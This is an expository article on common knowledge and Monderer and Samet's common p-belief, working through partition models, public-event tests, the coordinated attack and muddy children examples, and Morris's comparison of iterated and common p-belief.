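# Common knowledge and approximate common knowledge: how common p-belief differs from the exact notion

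## What common knowledge is and why anyone would approximate it

In epistemology and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lederman points out in *Common Knowledge* (2017) that this differs from the ordinary English sense, in which the facts in an encyclopedia are common knowledge. Philosophers have used the technical notion to explain conventions and communication, and game theorists use it to state what players may take for granted about one another. Because the notion is very demanding, Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" and called the result common p-belief.

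Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing a fact. Ann and Bob are in the same class, and each has been told privately that their instructor will be late. Neither knows that the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the same example with a whole class of students, any of whom might think that she alone has heard. When one student then says it out loud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that the others know that, and so on.

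### States, events and knowing

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) set out the mathematical model that economists generally use for such situations. It starts from a list of states, each a complete way things might be, including who has heard what. Exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states and represents the claim that the true state is in that set. Five states are enough to model Ann and Bob's situation.

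| State | Instructor late? | Ann cannot tell it from | Bob cannot tell it from | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time (no messages) | No | Bob only | Ann only | 0.50 |
| Ann only (gets a message) | Yes | Both privately | On time | 0.04 |
| Bob only (gets a message) | Yes | On time | Both privately | 0.04 |
| Both privately (get messages) | Yes | Ann only | Bob only | 0.36 |
| Announced (in front of both) | Yes | – | – | 0.06 |

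A person's information cell contains the true state and every state the person cannot tell apart from it. If Ann gets a private message, she cannot tell whether Bob got one too, so her cell is {Ann only, both privately}. If she hears nothing, her cell is {on time, Bob only}. If somebody makes the announcement in front of both students, each sees the other hear it, so each student's cell is {announced}. A person's cells never overlap, and together they cover all the states.

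A person knows an event when the person's whole cell lies inside it. The event "late" consists of every state except "on time". In the state "both privately", Ann's cell is {Ann only, both privately}. The instructor is late in both of these states, so Ann knows that the instructor is late. Bob's cell is {Bob only, both privately}, so he knows it too. An event is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, and "late" is mutual knowledge in two states, "both privately" and "announced".

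Those two states form a new event, "everyone knows that the instructor is late", and one can ask who knows *that*. In "both privately" Ann does not, because her cell contains "Ann only", where Bob has heard nothing. Bob does not either. In "announced" both of them do. The step can go on as long as one likes. Write K(E) for the set of states in which everyone knows E. Level-n knowledge of E is the event that results from applying K to E n times, and E is common knowledge in any state that belongs to level n for every n. In the example:

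- K(late) = {both privately, announced}
- K(K(late)) = {announced}
- K(K(K(late))) = {announced}

The set of states stays the same from the second step on, so "late" is common knowledge only in "announced". The set never grows as n rises, because nobody can know an event that is false, so level-5 knowledge implies levels 1 to 4.

The model assumes that Ann knows Bob's possible cells but not which one he is in. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information. If Ann is unsure whether Bob's phone is on, we can add states so that it is on in some and off in others. Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a small example of such an expansion.

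All the finite levels of knowledge lie between mutual and common knowledge, and Lederman discusses a series of examples, due to the philosopher Greco, that climb through them. A professor offers each student $10 if all of them write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. In the first version, she tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine. In the second, she whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. Every student then knows about Maine but has little reason to expect the others to write it. In the third, she whispers to each student that she has told everyone about Maine, but that only this student knows she has told everyone. Now everyone knows that everyone knows. Longer whispers add further levels, but the situation never seems quite as open as the announcement to the class at any finite level. Many philosophers have concluded that no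 finite number of levels is enough for that openness. Lederman thinks this conclusion can be challenged. Readers may doubt that students could follow such convoluted whispers, or trust each other to follow them. If they couldn't, the students lack the levels of knowledge they are supposed to have, and the examples prove less than they seem to.

### Probability and belief

Knowledge in this model is all or nothing. After a private message Ann does not know that Bob has heard, and so far it makes no difference whether his having heard is nearly certain or a remote chance. To tell these apart the model needs a common prior, which is one probability distribution over states from which everyone's beliefs follow by conditioning on their own information. The last column of the table is such a prior. Conditioning means discarding the states outside one's cell and rescaling the rest so that they add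 up to 1:

P(E given the cell) = P(E and the cell) / P(the cell)

If Ann gets a private message, her cell has prior probability 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. The 0.36 covers the case where Bob has also heard, so Ann assigns probability 0.36/0.40 = 0.9 to his having heard. If she gets no message, her cell has prior probability 0.54, and she assigns probability 0.04/0.54, about 0.07, to the instructor being late.

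A person p-believes an event when its probability, given the person's information, is at least p. With her private message, Ann 0.9-believes that Bob knows, although she does not know that he does. A p-belief can be wrong. In the state "Ann only", she holds the same 0.9-belief, but Bob has heard nothing. Even 1-belief can fall short of knowledge, though in a somewhat artificial way. In Liang's example, a person's information does not rule out a state to which the prior gives probability zero. The person is certain that the state is not the true one, but does not know it, because the state is still in the person's cell. Where every state has positive probability, 1-belief and knowledge coincide.

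It is a substantive assumption that the prior is *common*. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann adopted the assumption but conceded that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly about probabilities, which he partly attributed to errors in how people process information.

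### The attack game

What people know about each other's knowledge matters most when they have to act together. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, study a story adapted from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. Two generals are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if the enemy is unprepared and both attack at dawn. Otherwise, any attack fails. The first general has an intelligence report on the enemy's readiness. The second relies on the first to send messengers, who may get lost.

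Each general gains 1 from a joint attack on an unprepared enemy, loses M in a failed attack and gets 0 by holding back. M is greater than 1 because a general loses more in a defeat than he gains in a victory. With M = 4 and an unprepared enemy, the payoffs are as follows, with the first general's listed first.

| | Second general attacks | Second general holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **First general attacks** | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
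| **First general holds back** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If the enemy is prepared, a general who attacks loses 4 whatever the other one does, and holding back still yields 0.

An equilibrium is a plan for each player such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. It is strict if any such change makes the player worse off. If the generals have common knowledge that the enemy is unprepared, the game has two equilibria, leaving aside plans that involve tossing coins, and both are strict. In one, both generals attack, and dropping out alone lowers a general's payoff from 1 to 0. In the other, both hold back, and attacking alone lowers it from 0 to −4. Common knowledge thus makes the joint attack possible but doesn't guarantee it.

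Without common knowledge, each general has to guess whether the other will attack. Suppose the first general knows that the enemy is unprepared but thinks the second is only 50% likely to attack. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 on average, against 0 for holding back, so he should hold back even though he knows a joint attack would succeed. The second general may well know that the enemy is unprepared too. But if he suspects that the first is reasoning this way, he also has reason to hold back, and the first has to allow for that suspicion. Each general's decision depends on what he believes about the other's beliefs, including the other's beliefs about his own, and so on.

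### Where the idea came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that people cannot coordinate unless they all know what behavior to expect from one another. Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, and David Lewis gave the first full philosophical one in his book *Convention* (1969). *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen 2023) explains that Lewis started from a state of affairs, such as the announcement in class, rather than an infinite list. Everyone must have reason to believe that this state of affairs holds, and it must indicate to everyone both that everyone has reason to believe this and that the fact in question is true. Given suitable assumptions about shared standards of reasoning, an endless chain of reasons to believe follows, though people may have these reasons without ever forming the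 beliefs. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing guarantees that what is common will be knowledge, or even true. In 1976 Aumann independently defined common knowledge for two people in terms of information cells, and used his definition to prove that two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event. Economists adopted Aumann's version. Whether it captures what Lewis meant is still disputed, and the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden have argued that the two accounts are irreconcilable.

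### Two ways to weaken it

Lederman is not persuaded by the frequent objection that common knowledge requires knowing an infinite list of things, which cannot fit into a finite mind. He already has infinitely many beliefs about Santa Claus, because for every number n greater than zero, he believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times.

Morris and Shin raise a more serious worry, which is that common knowledge is "an excessively strong requirement" for facts learned from good but fallible sources, as most facts are. The example of Ann and Bob shows why. Suppose we add a sixth state in which somebody makes the announcement but Bob is daydreaming and misses it, and Ann cannot tell this state from "announced". Her cell after the announcement now contains a state in which Bob has heard nothing, so she no longer knows that he knows. "Late" was common knowledge in "announced", but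 it is now only mutual knowledge there, because level 2 fails. Even if the probability of the daydream were one in a million, and Ann were therefore more than 99.99 percent sure that Bob had heard, common knowledge would still be gone. Yet people coordinate, and languages work, on evidence no better than this. Morris and Shin therefore ask what form of approximate common knowledge is enough for a reasonable level of coordination.

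There are two obvious ways to relax the definition, and Liang has a neat pair of names for them: "almost-common" knowledge and common "almost-knowledge".

Almost-common knowledge requires knowledge, as common knowledge does, but only up to some large finite number of levels. Suppose the first general sends a messenger if the enemy is unprepared, the second sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger goes missing. Each messenger who arrives adds one level. After ten arrivals, the generals have level-10 knowledge that the enemy is unprepared, but not level-11 knowledge. Most people would consider ten levels, or a hundred, very close to common knowledge.

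Common almost-knowledge, which Monderer and Samet call common p-belief, keeps every level of common knowledge but weakens "know" to "believe with probability at least p". *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that several definitions that agree for knowledge differ when p is below 1. In Monderer and Samet's version, everyone p-believes the event, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

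The two relaxations, requiring fewer levels and requiring a lower probability, can give very different results, as the original five states show. When Ann and Bob have each had a private message, their knowledge reaches only level 1. With p at 0.9, however, both believe that the instructor is late, both give probability 0.9 to the other's believing it, and every further level holds in the same way, so they have common 0.9-belief.

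## Checking whether something is exactly common knowledge

Before asking how near a group is to common knowledge, we need a way to tell whether it has the exact thing. If Kⁿ(E) stands for level-n knowledge of E, the set of states in which E is common knowledge is

C(E) = K¹(E) ∩ K²(E) ∩ K³(E) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means taking only the states that the sets share. The list of levels is endless, but if there are finitely many states, we only need to check finitely many levels. Each level lies inside the one before, so it either loses at least one state or repeats the previous level, and once a level repeats, all later ones do too. If E contains five states, nothing can change after the fifth level.

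A shorter test replaces the levels with public events, which are events that everyone knows whenever they happen. In symbols, F is public if F lies inside K(F). E is common knowledge in a state if and only if some public event contains that state and lies inside E. *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge* (Lismont and Mongin, 1994) credits this version to the economist Milgrom, who restated Aumann's definition in 1981.

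In the example of Ann and Bob, the event {announced} is public, because both students know of the announcement whenever somebody makes it in front of them. The instructor is late in that state, so {announced} is a subset of "late". These two facts show that "late" is common knowledge in that state.

### Why the two definitions agree

Suppose first that F is a public event that contains the true state and lies inside E. At every state in F, everyone's cell lies inside F and therefore inside E, so everyone knows E. Therefore F lies inside K¹(E). Since F is a public event inside K¹(E), the same argument shows that it lies inside K²(E), then K³(E), and so on. The true state is in F, so it belongs to every Kⁿ(E).

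Now suppose that E is common knowledge in the true state. We need a public event that contains the true state and lies inside E, and C(E) is one. It contains the true state by assumption, and it lies inside E because nobody can know an event that is false. To see that it is public, take any state in C(E) and any person. For every n, the state belongs to level n+1, so the person's cell there lies inside level n. The cell therefore lies inside all the levels, and so inside C(E), which means that the person knows C(E).

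So whenever something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. If one member of the group doubts whether E is common knowledge, it isn't. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Jon Barwise used this circular property as the definition, so that E is common knowledge when everyone knows both E and that E is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this condition does not single out one event, since an impossible event satisfies it too. Barwise therefore took the largest event that satisfies it, which is C(E) again.

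### Following the chains

To check whether E is common knowledge, one can find the smallest public event that contains the true state. It consists of the true state, every state that somebody cannot tell apart from it, every state that somebody cannot tell apart from one of those, and so on until there is nothing left to add. Together these states form a public event, and any public event that contains the true state must contain them all. E is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every one of them.

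Liang pictures an ant on a diagram that shows each person's cells in a separate row. The ant can walk anywhere within a cell and jump between rows at the same state. E is common knowledge if the ant cannot reach a state where E is false.

Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues (1995) prove in *Reasoning about Knowledge* that a group has level-n knowledge of E exactly when E is true in every state reachable in n steps, where each step leads to a state that someone in the group cannot rule out. The length of the shortest chain to a state where E is false is therefore the first level that fails. When Ann and Bob have each had a private message, Ann cannot rule out "Ann only", and in "Ann only" Bob cannot rule out "on time", where E is false. This shortest chain has two steps, so level 1 holds and level 2 fails.

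### A chain of six states

Longer chains give more levels. The following example has two people and six states, numbered 0 to 5. The event E = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is false only in state 0.

- Person 1's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}.
- Person 2's cells are {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}.

This can be read as a short version of the generals' story, with at most four messengers. Person 1 is the general with the intelligence report. In state 0 the enemy is prepared and nobody sets out. In state 1 the enemy is unprepared, but the first messenger gets lost. In state 2 the first messenger arrives, but the second, who carries the reply, gets lost. In state 5 all four arrive. A general who has sent a messenger and heard nothing back cannot tell whether that messenger or the reply got lost, so each cell pairs neighboring states. Liang finds the same pattern, but with no last state, in a story about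 e-mails and automatic confirmations.

To find the levels, we check at each step which cells lie entirely inside the previous set.

| Claim | Person 1 knows it in | Person 2 knows it in | Both know it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 (level 1) |
| Level 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 (level 2) |
| Level 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 (level 3) |
| Level 3 | 5 | 4, 5 | 5 (level 4) |
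| Level 4 | 5 | nowhere | nowhere (level 5) |

State 5 is the best case, but the two people have only four levels of knowledge of E there. In state 5, person 2 cannot rule out state 4. In state 4, person 1 cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, person 2 cannot rule out state 2. In state 2, person 1 cannot rule out state 1. In state 1, person 2 cannot rule out state 0, where E is false. This chain has five steps, so level 5 fails.

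In state 5, person 1 knows that person 2 knows that person 1 knows that person 2 knows that person 1 knows E. The other alternating fifth-level claim, which starts with person 2, is false. Level-5 knowledge requires every fifth-level claim to be true, whatever the order of the people in it, so the two people don't have level-5 knowledge of E in this state.

The public-event test gives the same answer more quickly. A public event that contains state 5 must also contain 4, then 3, and so on down to 0. The same argument works from any other state, so the only public event that can happen is the full set of six states. That set includes state 0, where E is false, so E is not common knowledge at any state.

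Suppose instead that person 2 can tell state 0 from state 1, perhaps because the enemy's camp is visible from both hilltops. The cell {0, 1} splits into {0} and {1}, and nothing else changes. The event {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is now public, so E is common knowledge in all of those five states, including state 1, where person 2 previously did not know E.

### What the endless list is for

The endless list of levels defines common knowledge but doesn't describe how people acquire it, and nobody has to work through it one level at a time. In the altered example, splitting one cell settled every level at once. Whether a human mind could hold all those levels is a separate question.

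No finite number of levels of knowledge guarantees common knowledge. If we extend the chain to state 101, the two people have 100 levels of knowledge in that state but still no common knowledge. For any larger number, a longer chain gives the same result.

The muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and colleagues analyze, shows that the missing levels can matter. Several children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if her own forehead is muddy, and they all answer at the same time. The children are truthful and reason perfectly.

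Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both already know what the father tells them, because each can see the other. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows until the father announces it. When Bob answers "No" to the first question, she reasons that he would have said "Yes" if he had seen only clean foreheads. He must have seen mud on hers, so she answers "Yes" to the second question. Bob reasons the same way about her. With k muddy children, the first "Yes" comes at the k-th question. If the father never makes the announcement, they answer "No" every time he asks.

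A state lists which foreheads are muddy, and no child can distinguish two states that differ only in her own forehead. With k muddy children, the shortest chain to the state in which everyone is clean has k steps, each changing one forehead from muddy to clean. Before the father speaks, the children therefore have level k−1 knowledge that somebody is muddy, but not level k. His announcement removes every link to the all-clean state, so it becomes common knowledge that somebody is muddy.

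Any fixed number of muddy children can solve the puzzle without full common knowledge. If k children are muddy, they can work out the answer with level k but not with level k−1. A finite number of levels can therefore be enough for a given task, but the number depends on the task, and no single number is enough for every version of the puzzle.

The announcement works because it is public, not just because every child hears it. Fagin and colleagues imagine that the father instead tells each child privately, while each child has secretly planted microphones on all the others. Every child then knows that every child has heard, but they still lack common knowledge because nobody knows about the other children's microphones. When the father speaks to all of them together, they are in a situation where everyone knows that somebody is muddy and that they are in that situation. This assumes that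 they all take in the announcement at the same moment, which may not happen with real messages.

### Why remote doubts count

These tests don't use probabilities. We needed only the cells to find the levels in the chain example, so the table would be the same whether state 0 had a prior probability of one half or one in a billion.

In state 5, person 1 knows the true state and person 2 knows that it is 4 or 5. Both have ruled out state 0, and each knows that the other has. It may seem perverse that state 0 still prevents common knowledge, but it does because a chain of what each person thinks the other might consider possible leads back to it. The same problem can arise in the muddy children puzzle. Suppose three children are muddy and Alice thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that Charlie missed the announcement. Then she cannot answer "Yes" to the third question, even if Charlie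 heard the announcement and Bob knows he did.

State 0 would stay in person 2's cell {0, 1} even if its prior probability were exactly zero. If only state 0 had probability zero, then in states 1 to 5 both people would assign probability 1 to E, to the other's assigning probability 1 to E, and so on at every level, but E would still not be common knowledge. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) define common knowledge using probabilities in *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*, and they have to put a condition on the conditional probabilities to make their definition equivalent to the one based on information.

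A doubt breaks common knowledge of E only if it lies on a chain that ends in a state where E is false. After the announcement in class, for example, Ann may not know why the instructor is late, or whether Bob minds. Including these possibilities would add states and enlarge the cells, but the instructor is late in every state that the chains can now reach.

The answer therefore depends on which states we include in the model. Anything true in every listed state is common knowledge, since no chain can lead to a state where it is false. The muddy children model has no state in which a child is blind, so it assumes common knowledge that they can all see. Leaving out even a far-fetched possibility can change the answer. Anyone who concludes that a real group has common knowledge should check whether some omitted possibility, such as a listener who was daydreaming, would rule it out.

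### What the cells take for granted

Cells that never overlap also embody assumptions about knowledge itself. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, derives the cells instead of starting with them. He treats a state as a complete list of true statements, including statements about who knows what. A state is possible for a person if everything the person knows is true in it. The possible states form non-overlapping cells if knowledge has these properties:

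- Whatever a person knows is true.
- A person who knows something knows that he knows it.
- A person who does not know something knows that he does not know it.

Without the first property we are dealing with belief, and the states a person considers possible may not include the true one. Suppose Ann and Bob misread a noticeboard together, so that each is sure that the instructor will be late and that the other has read the same thing. "Late" can then be common belief even though the instructor is on time. *Belief closure* (Lismont and Mongin, 1995) gives a test for such cases. An event is belief-closed if everyone believes it whenever it is true. E is common belief if everyone believes some belief-closed event that lies inside E. The main difference from the earlier test is that the true state need not belong to that event.

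The second property can fail when people's senses are imprecise. Suppose someone judges the temperature by feel, in whole degrees, and cannot tell neighboring temperatures apart. At 20 degrees he considers 19, 20 and 21 possible, so he knows that it is above 18. But he cannot rule out 19, and at 19 he would consider 18 possible and would not know this. At 20 he therefore does not know that he knows it. His sets of possible states overlap, so a chain of neighboring temperatures connects any temperature to any other. The test still works, but even in a group of one, a claim about the temperature fails it unless the claim is true at every temperature in the model.

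Philosophers and logicians have criticized the third property most. Lismont and Mongin object in their 1994 survey that it seems to make people aware of things they have never thought about, such as the capital of Vanuatu. Suppose that when Bob gets a message, he considers only "message" possible, but when none arrives, it does not occur to him to conclude anything from the silence, so he considers both "message" and "no message" possible. He could have ruled out "message" by noticing that he had not heard anything. The confusion now goes only from "no message" to "message", and we have to follow the chains in that direction.

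With proper cells, if E is not common knowledge, that fact is itself common knowledge, because every state that the chains can reach has the same smallest public event. People in such a model can therefore never wrongly suppose that they have common knowledge. If the third property fails, they lose this guarantee. Samet shows that Aumann's result about disagreement still holds without the property. But dropping it is not enough to model people who are entirely unaware of a possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1998 proof by Dekel and colleagues that standard models of this kind cannot represent unawareness.

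The whole approach also assumes that a person knows everything that follows from her information, and this would remain true even if we let the cells overlap. The first half of the proof used this assumption to move from knowing F to knowing E. A muddy child who reasons slowly may not satisfy it, since she may have all the information she needs and still answer "No". The second half used a similar assumption, that a person who knows each of the infinitely many levels also knows all of them together. In *Belief closure*, Lismont and Mongin study more general models in which people may believe two things separately without believing them together. In these models, a public event still implies every level, but every level can hold without a public event behind them, so the two definitions are no longer equivalent.

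## Checking whether something is approximately common knowledge

Unlike the exact tests, a test for Monderer and Samet's common p-belief has to take account of how likely each doubt is. In symbols, person i p-believes E in the states

Bᵢᵖ(E) = all states where P(E given i's cell) ≥ p

and Bᵖ(E) is the set of states where everyone p-believes E. Repeating this step without end gives the set of states where E is common p-belief:

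Cᵖ(E) = Bᵖ(E) ∩ Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E)) ∩ Bᵖ(Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E))) ∩ …

Common p-belief also has a finite definition, modeled on public events. An evident p-belief event is one that everyone p-believes whenever it happens, so F is evident if it lies inside Bᵖ(F). E is common p-belief in a state if and only if some evident p-belief event contains that state and lies inside Bᵖ(E). Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020), in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, think this definition is closer to how people might reason, since nobody works through an infinite list of beliefs about beliefs.

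This test requires only that everyone p-believes E throughout the evident event, whereas the exact test requires the public event to lie inside E itself. The requirement is weaker because a p-belief can be false. Suppose Ann and Bob together read a noticeboard whose notices are right nine times in ten. When they see a notice that the instructor will be late, neither can tell whether it is correct, so both give "late" a probability of 0.9 either way. "Late" is then common 0.9-belief even when the notice is wrong.

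Such mistakes can't be too frequent. Pacuit and Yang (2025) prove in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* that, by a person's own prior, the probability of E given that she p-believes E is at least p. This follows from averaging over the cells in which she p-believes E, since E has probability at least p in each of them.

### Why the two definitions still agree

The endless and finite definitions can disagree in models where people may believe two things separately but not together. *Iterative and fixed point common belief* shows that in such models they can still disagree even if we continue the levels past infinity. p-belief also allows people to believe two things separately but not together. Someone about to roll a ten-sided die 0.9-believes that it won't land on 1 and 0.9-believes that it won't land on 2, but gives both together a probability of only 0.8. We therefore need a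 proof that the two definitions agree for p-belief.

Call Bᵖ(E) level 1, Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E)) level 2, and so on. Suppose that F is an evident p-belief event that contains the true state and lies inside level 1. Anyone who p-believes an event also p-believes every event that contains it. At every state in F, everyone p-believes F and therefore level 1, so F lies inside level 2. Repeating this argument shows that F lies inside every level, so the true state belongs to every level.

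For the other direction, we need an evident p-belief event that contains the true state, and Cᵖ(E) is such an event. The first step in showing this is that each level lies inside the one before. Assume p is above zero. If Ann p-believes that everyone p-believes E, her cell must contain at least one state where she p-believes E. Her beliefs are the same throughout her cell, so she p-believes E in the true state too. The same goes for everyone else, so level 2 lies inside level 1, and the same argument applies to each later level.

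At any state in Cᵖ(E), any given person assigns each level a probability of at least p. As the levels shrink, these probabilities fall toward the probability of their intersection, Cᵖ(E). Since none of them is below p, their limit isn't either, so she p-believes Cᵖ(E). The problem in the die example doesn't arise here because the levels are nested. Anyone who p-believes level 2 also p-believes level 1, so there are no separate beliefs to combine.

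Cᵖ(E) is also the largest evident p-belief event inside Bᵖ(E), because the first half of the proof puts every other one inside it.

### Deleting states

If there are finitely many states, we can find Cᵖ(E) as follows:

1. Keep only the states where everyone gives E a probability of at least p.
2. Delete every state where someone gives the remaining set a probability below p.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

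E is common p-belief in the states that are left. The procedure starts from the states where everyone p-believes E, rather than the states where E is true, so that it keeps cases like the mistaken noticeboard. Morris notes that his characterization of common p-belief doesn't assume a common prior, so we can calculate each person's beliefs from her own prior.

With Ann and Bob's original five states and p = 0.9, the first step leaves "both privately" and "announced". After a private message, Ann and Bob each give these two states a combined probability of exactly 0.9, so neither state is deleted. With p = 0.95, the first round deletes "both privately" and leaves only "announced".

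In the chain example, person 1's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, person 2's are {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, and E is false only in state 0. Suppose first that the six states are equally likely. In state 1, person 2 gives E a probability of 1/2. If p is 1/2 or less, the first step keeps states 1 to 5. In each of those states, both people give the set of kept states a probability of at least 1/2, so E is common p-belief in all five.

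If p is above 1/2, we remove state 1 in the first round. In state 2, person 1 cannot rule out state 1, so he gives the remaining set a probability of only 1/2. This is below p, so we remove state 2 as well. We then have to remove state 3 for the same reason, and so on to the end of the chain. The sets that remain after each round are the same ones we found for the levels of knowledge, so with equal weights, we remove the same states with a threshold of 0.51 as we do when we require certainty.

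We now give the states the weights 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1 and divide by 14 to get probabilities. These weights would fit a case where the first messenger usually gets through but the reply usually gets lost. Person 1's cell {1, 2} now has a total weight of 10, and 9 of that is on state 2. In state 2, he therefore gives the remaining set a probability of 0.9, and the deletions stop.

| States left with p = 0.9 | Equal weights | Weights 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1 |
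|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| After one round of deletion | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| After two rounds | 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| After three rounds | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| After four rounds | none | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

E is now common 0.9-belief in states 2 to 5, although the cells and every level of knowledge are the same as before. In state 2, the two people have common 0.9-belief in E but still only one level of knowledge of it. With equal weights, they had four levels in state 5 but no common p-belief for any p above 1/2. The number of levels of knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how close a group is to common p-belief.

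The deletions stop here because of the ratio between the weights of states 1 and 2, which share a cell, so the weights of states 3, 4 and 5 don't matter. If we put the weight of 9 on state 4 instead, the deletions continue through states 2 and 3 until person 1's cell {3, 4} stops them, and E is common 0.9-belief only in states 4 and 5.

The result can also depend sharply on p. With the weights 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1 and p = 0.91, person 1's belief in state 2 falls just below p. The test then deletes every state, even state 5, where person 1 knows that all the messengers arrived. Anyone who uses the test with estimated probabilities should try a few values on either side of p.

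The deletion rule removes a state if even one person's belief falls short, so in a crowd of a thousand, one person who wasn't listening may be enough to prevent common p-belief. Burrell and Schoenebeck relax this by requiring only that at least a given fraction of the group p-believes an event whenever it happens. Their version also has an endless and a finite definition, which they prove equivalent.

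### Does doubt build up from level to level?

Common p-belief need not fade as the levels rise, though multiplying the probabilities might suggest that it must. If Ann is 90 percent sure that Bob has heard, and he is 90 percent sure about her, multiplying would make her only 81 percent sure at the next level and less than 35 percent sure by the tenth.

She shouldn't, and the five-state example shows why. In the states "Bob only", "both privately" and "announced", Bob 0.9-believes that the instructor is late. In the same three states, he also 0.9-believes that Ann 0.9-believes it, and all the longer claims of this kind that start with Bob are true. After a private message, Ann therefore gives every one of these claims the same probability, 0.9.

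Ann's only doubt is whether Bob got his message. If he did, every further level of belief follows. The threshold is p at every level, not p to the power n. Each level is a fact about what someone believes, and these facts can all hold or all fail together. Multiplying would be right if each level depended on a separate chance event, as when ten couriers pass on a message and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing it.

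Higher levels can still fail, as they do in the chain with equal weights. They fail because the deletions have reached the true state; the required probability does not fall from one level to the next. With finitely many states, either the deletions stop before they reach the true state and all the levels hold, or some level fails and so do all the levels after it.

### Believing things separately and together

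With knowledge, "everyone knows E, and everyone knows that everyone knows E" is equivalent to "everyone knows that both E and 'everyone knows E' are true". The die example shows that the corresponding conditions for p-belief can differ, which is why Morris's definitions are not equivalent.

In one variant, everyone p-believes E, everyone p-believes *both* E and that everyone p-believes E, and so on. Morris calls this repeated common p-belief, and attributes it to Börgers and to Fagin and Halpern. It implies common p-belief. The converse holds with a slightly lower threshold. If someone gives each of two events a probability of at least p, each can fail with probability at most 1 − p, so both hold with probability at least

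1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

Suppose E is common p-belief, and let F be the evident p-belief event that makes it so. Throughout F, everyone p-believes F and p-believes E, so everyone assigns probability at least 2p − 1 to both occurring together. E is therefore repeated common (2p − 1)-belief. Common 0.99-belief guarantees repeated common 0.98-belief, and because the loss is so small, Morris doesn't pursue the variant. At p = 0.6, however, common p-belief guarantees only repeated common 0.2-belief.

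The gap is much larger for iterated p-belief, which is defined one person at a time. E is iterated p-belief for person 1 if she p-believes E, p-believes that person 2 p-believes E, p-believes that person 2 p-believes that she p-believes E, and so on. It is iterated p-belief in the group if the same also holds with the roles swapped. People often describe common knowledge this way, as "I know that you know that I know". Common p-belief implies iterated p-belief, because anyone who p-believes that both people p-believe something also p-believes that each of them does.

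Morris shows with six equally likely states that the converse fails. Call the states a to f, and let E = {a, b, c}.

- Person 1's cells are {a, b}, {c}, {d} and {e, f}.
- Person 2's cells are {a, c, d} and {b, e, f}.

With p = 0.6, we get the following.

| Claim ("believes" means 0.6-believes) | True in |
|---|---|
| 1 believes E | a, b, c |
| 2 believes E | a, c, d |
| 1 believes that 2 believes E | c, d |
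| 2 believes that 1 believes E | a, c, d |
| 1 believes that 2 believes that 1 believes E | c, d |
| 2 believes that 1 believes that 2 believes E | a, c, d |

Longer claims only give the last two sets again. State c is in every row, and no other state is, so E is iterated 0.6-belief only at c.

The deletion procedure gives a different result. Both people 0.6-believe E in a and c. In a, person 1 cannot rule out b and so gives {a, c} a probability of only 1/2, which is below 0.6, so the procedure deletes a. In c, person 2 cannot rule out a or d and so gives the remaining set {c} a probability of 1/3, so the procedure deletes c too. Nothing is left, so E is not common 0.6-belief anywhere.

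Person 2's beliefs in state c show what went wrong. She gives probability 2/3 to person 1 believing E (true in a and c), and 2/3 to person 1 believing that she believes E (true in c and d). Each probability is high enough to count as belief, but the two claims are true together only in c, which she gives just 1/3.

Morris proves that no level of iterated belief below 1 guarantees even a modest level of common belief in all models. For any p below 1 and any r above 1/2 but no higher than p, he constructs a case where an event is iterated p-belief with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but never common r-belief. For example, an event can be iterated 0.999-belief 99.9 percent of the time without being common 0.501-belief in any state.

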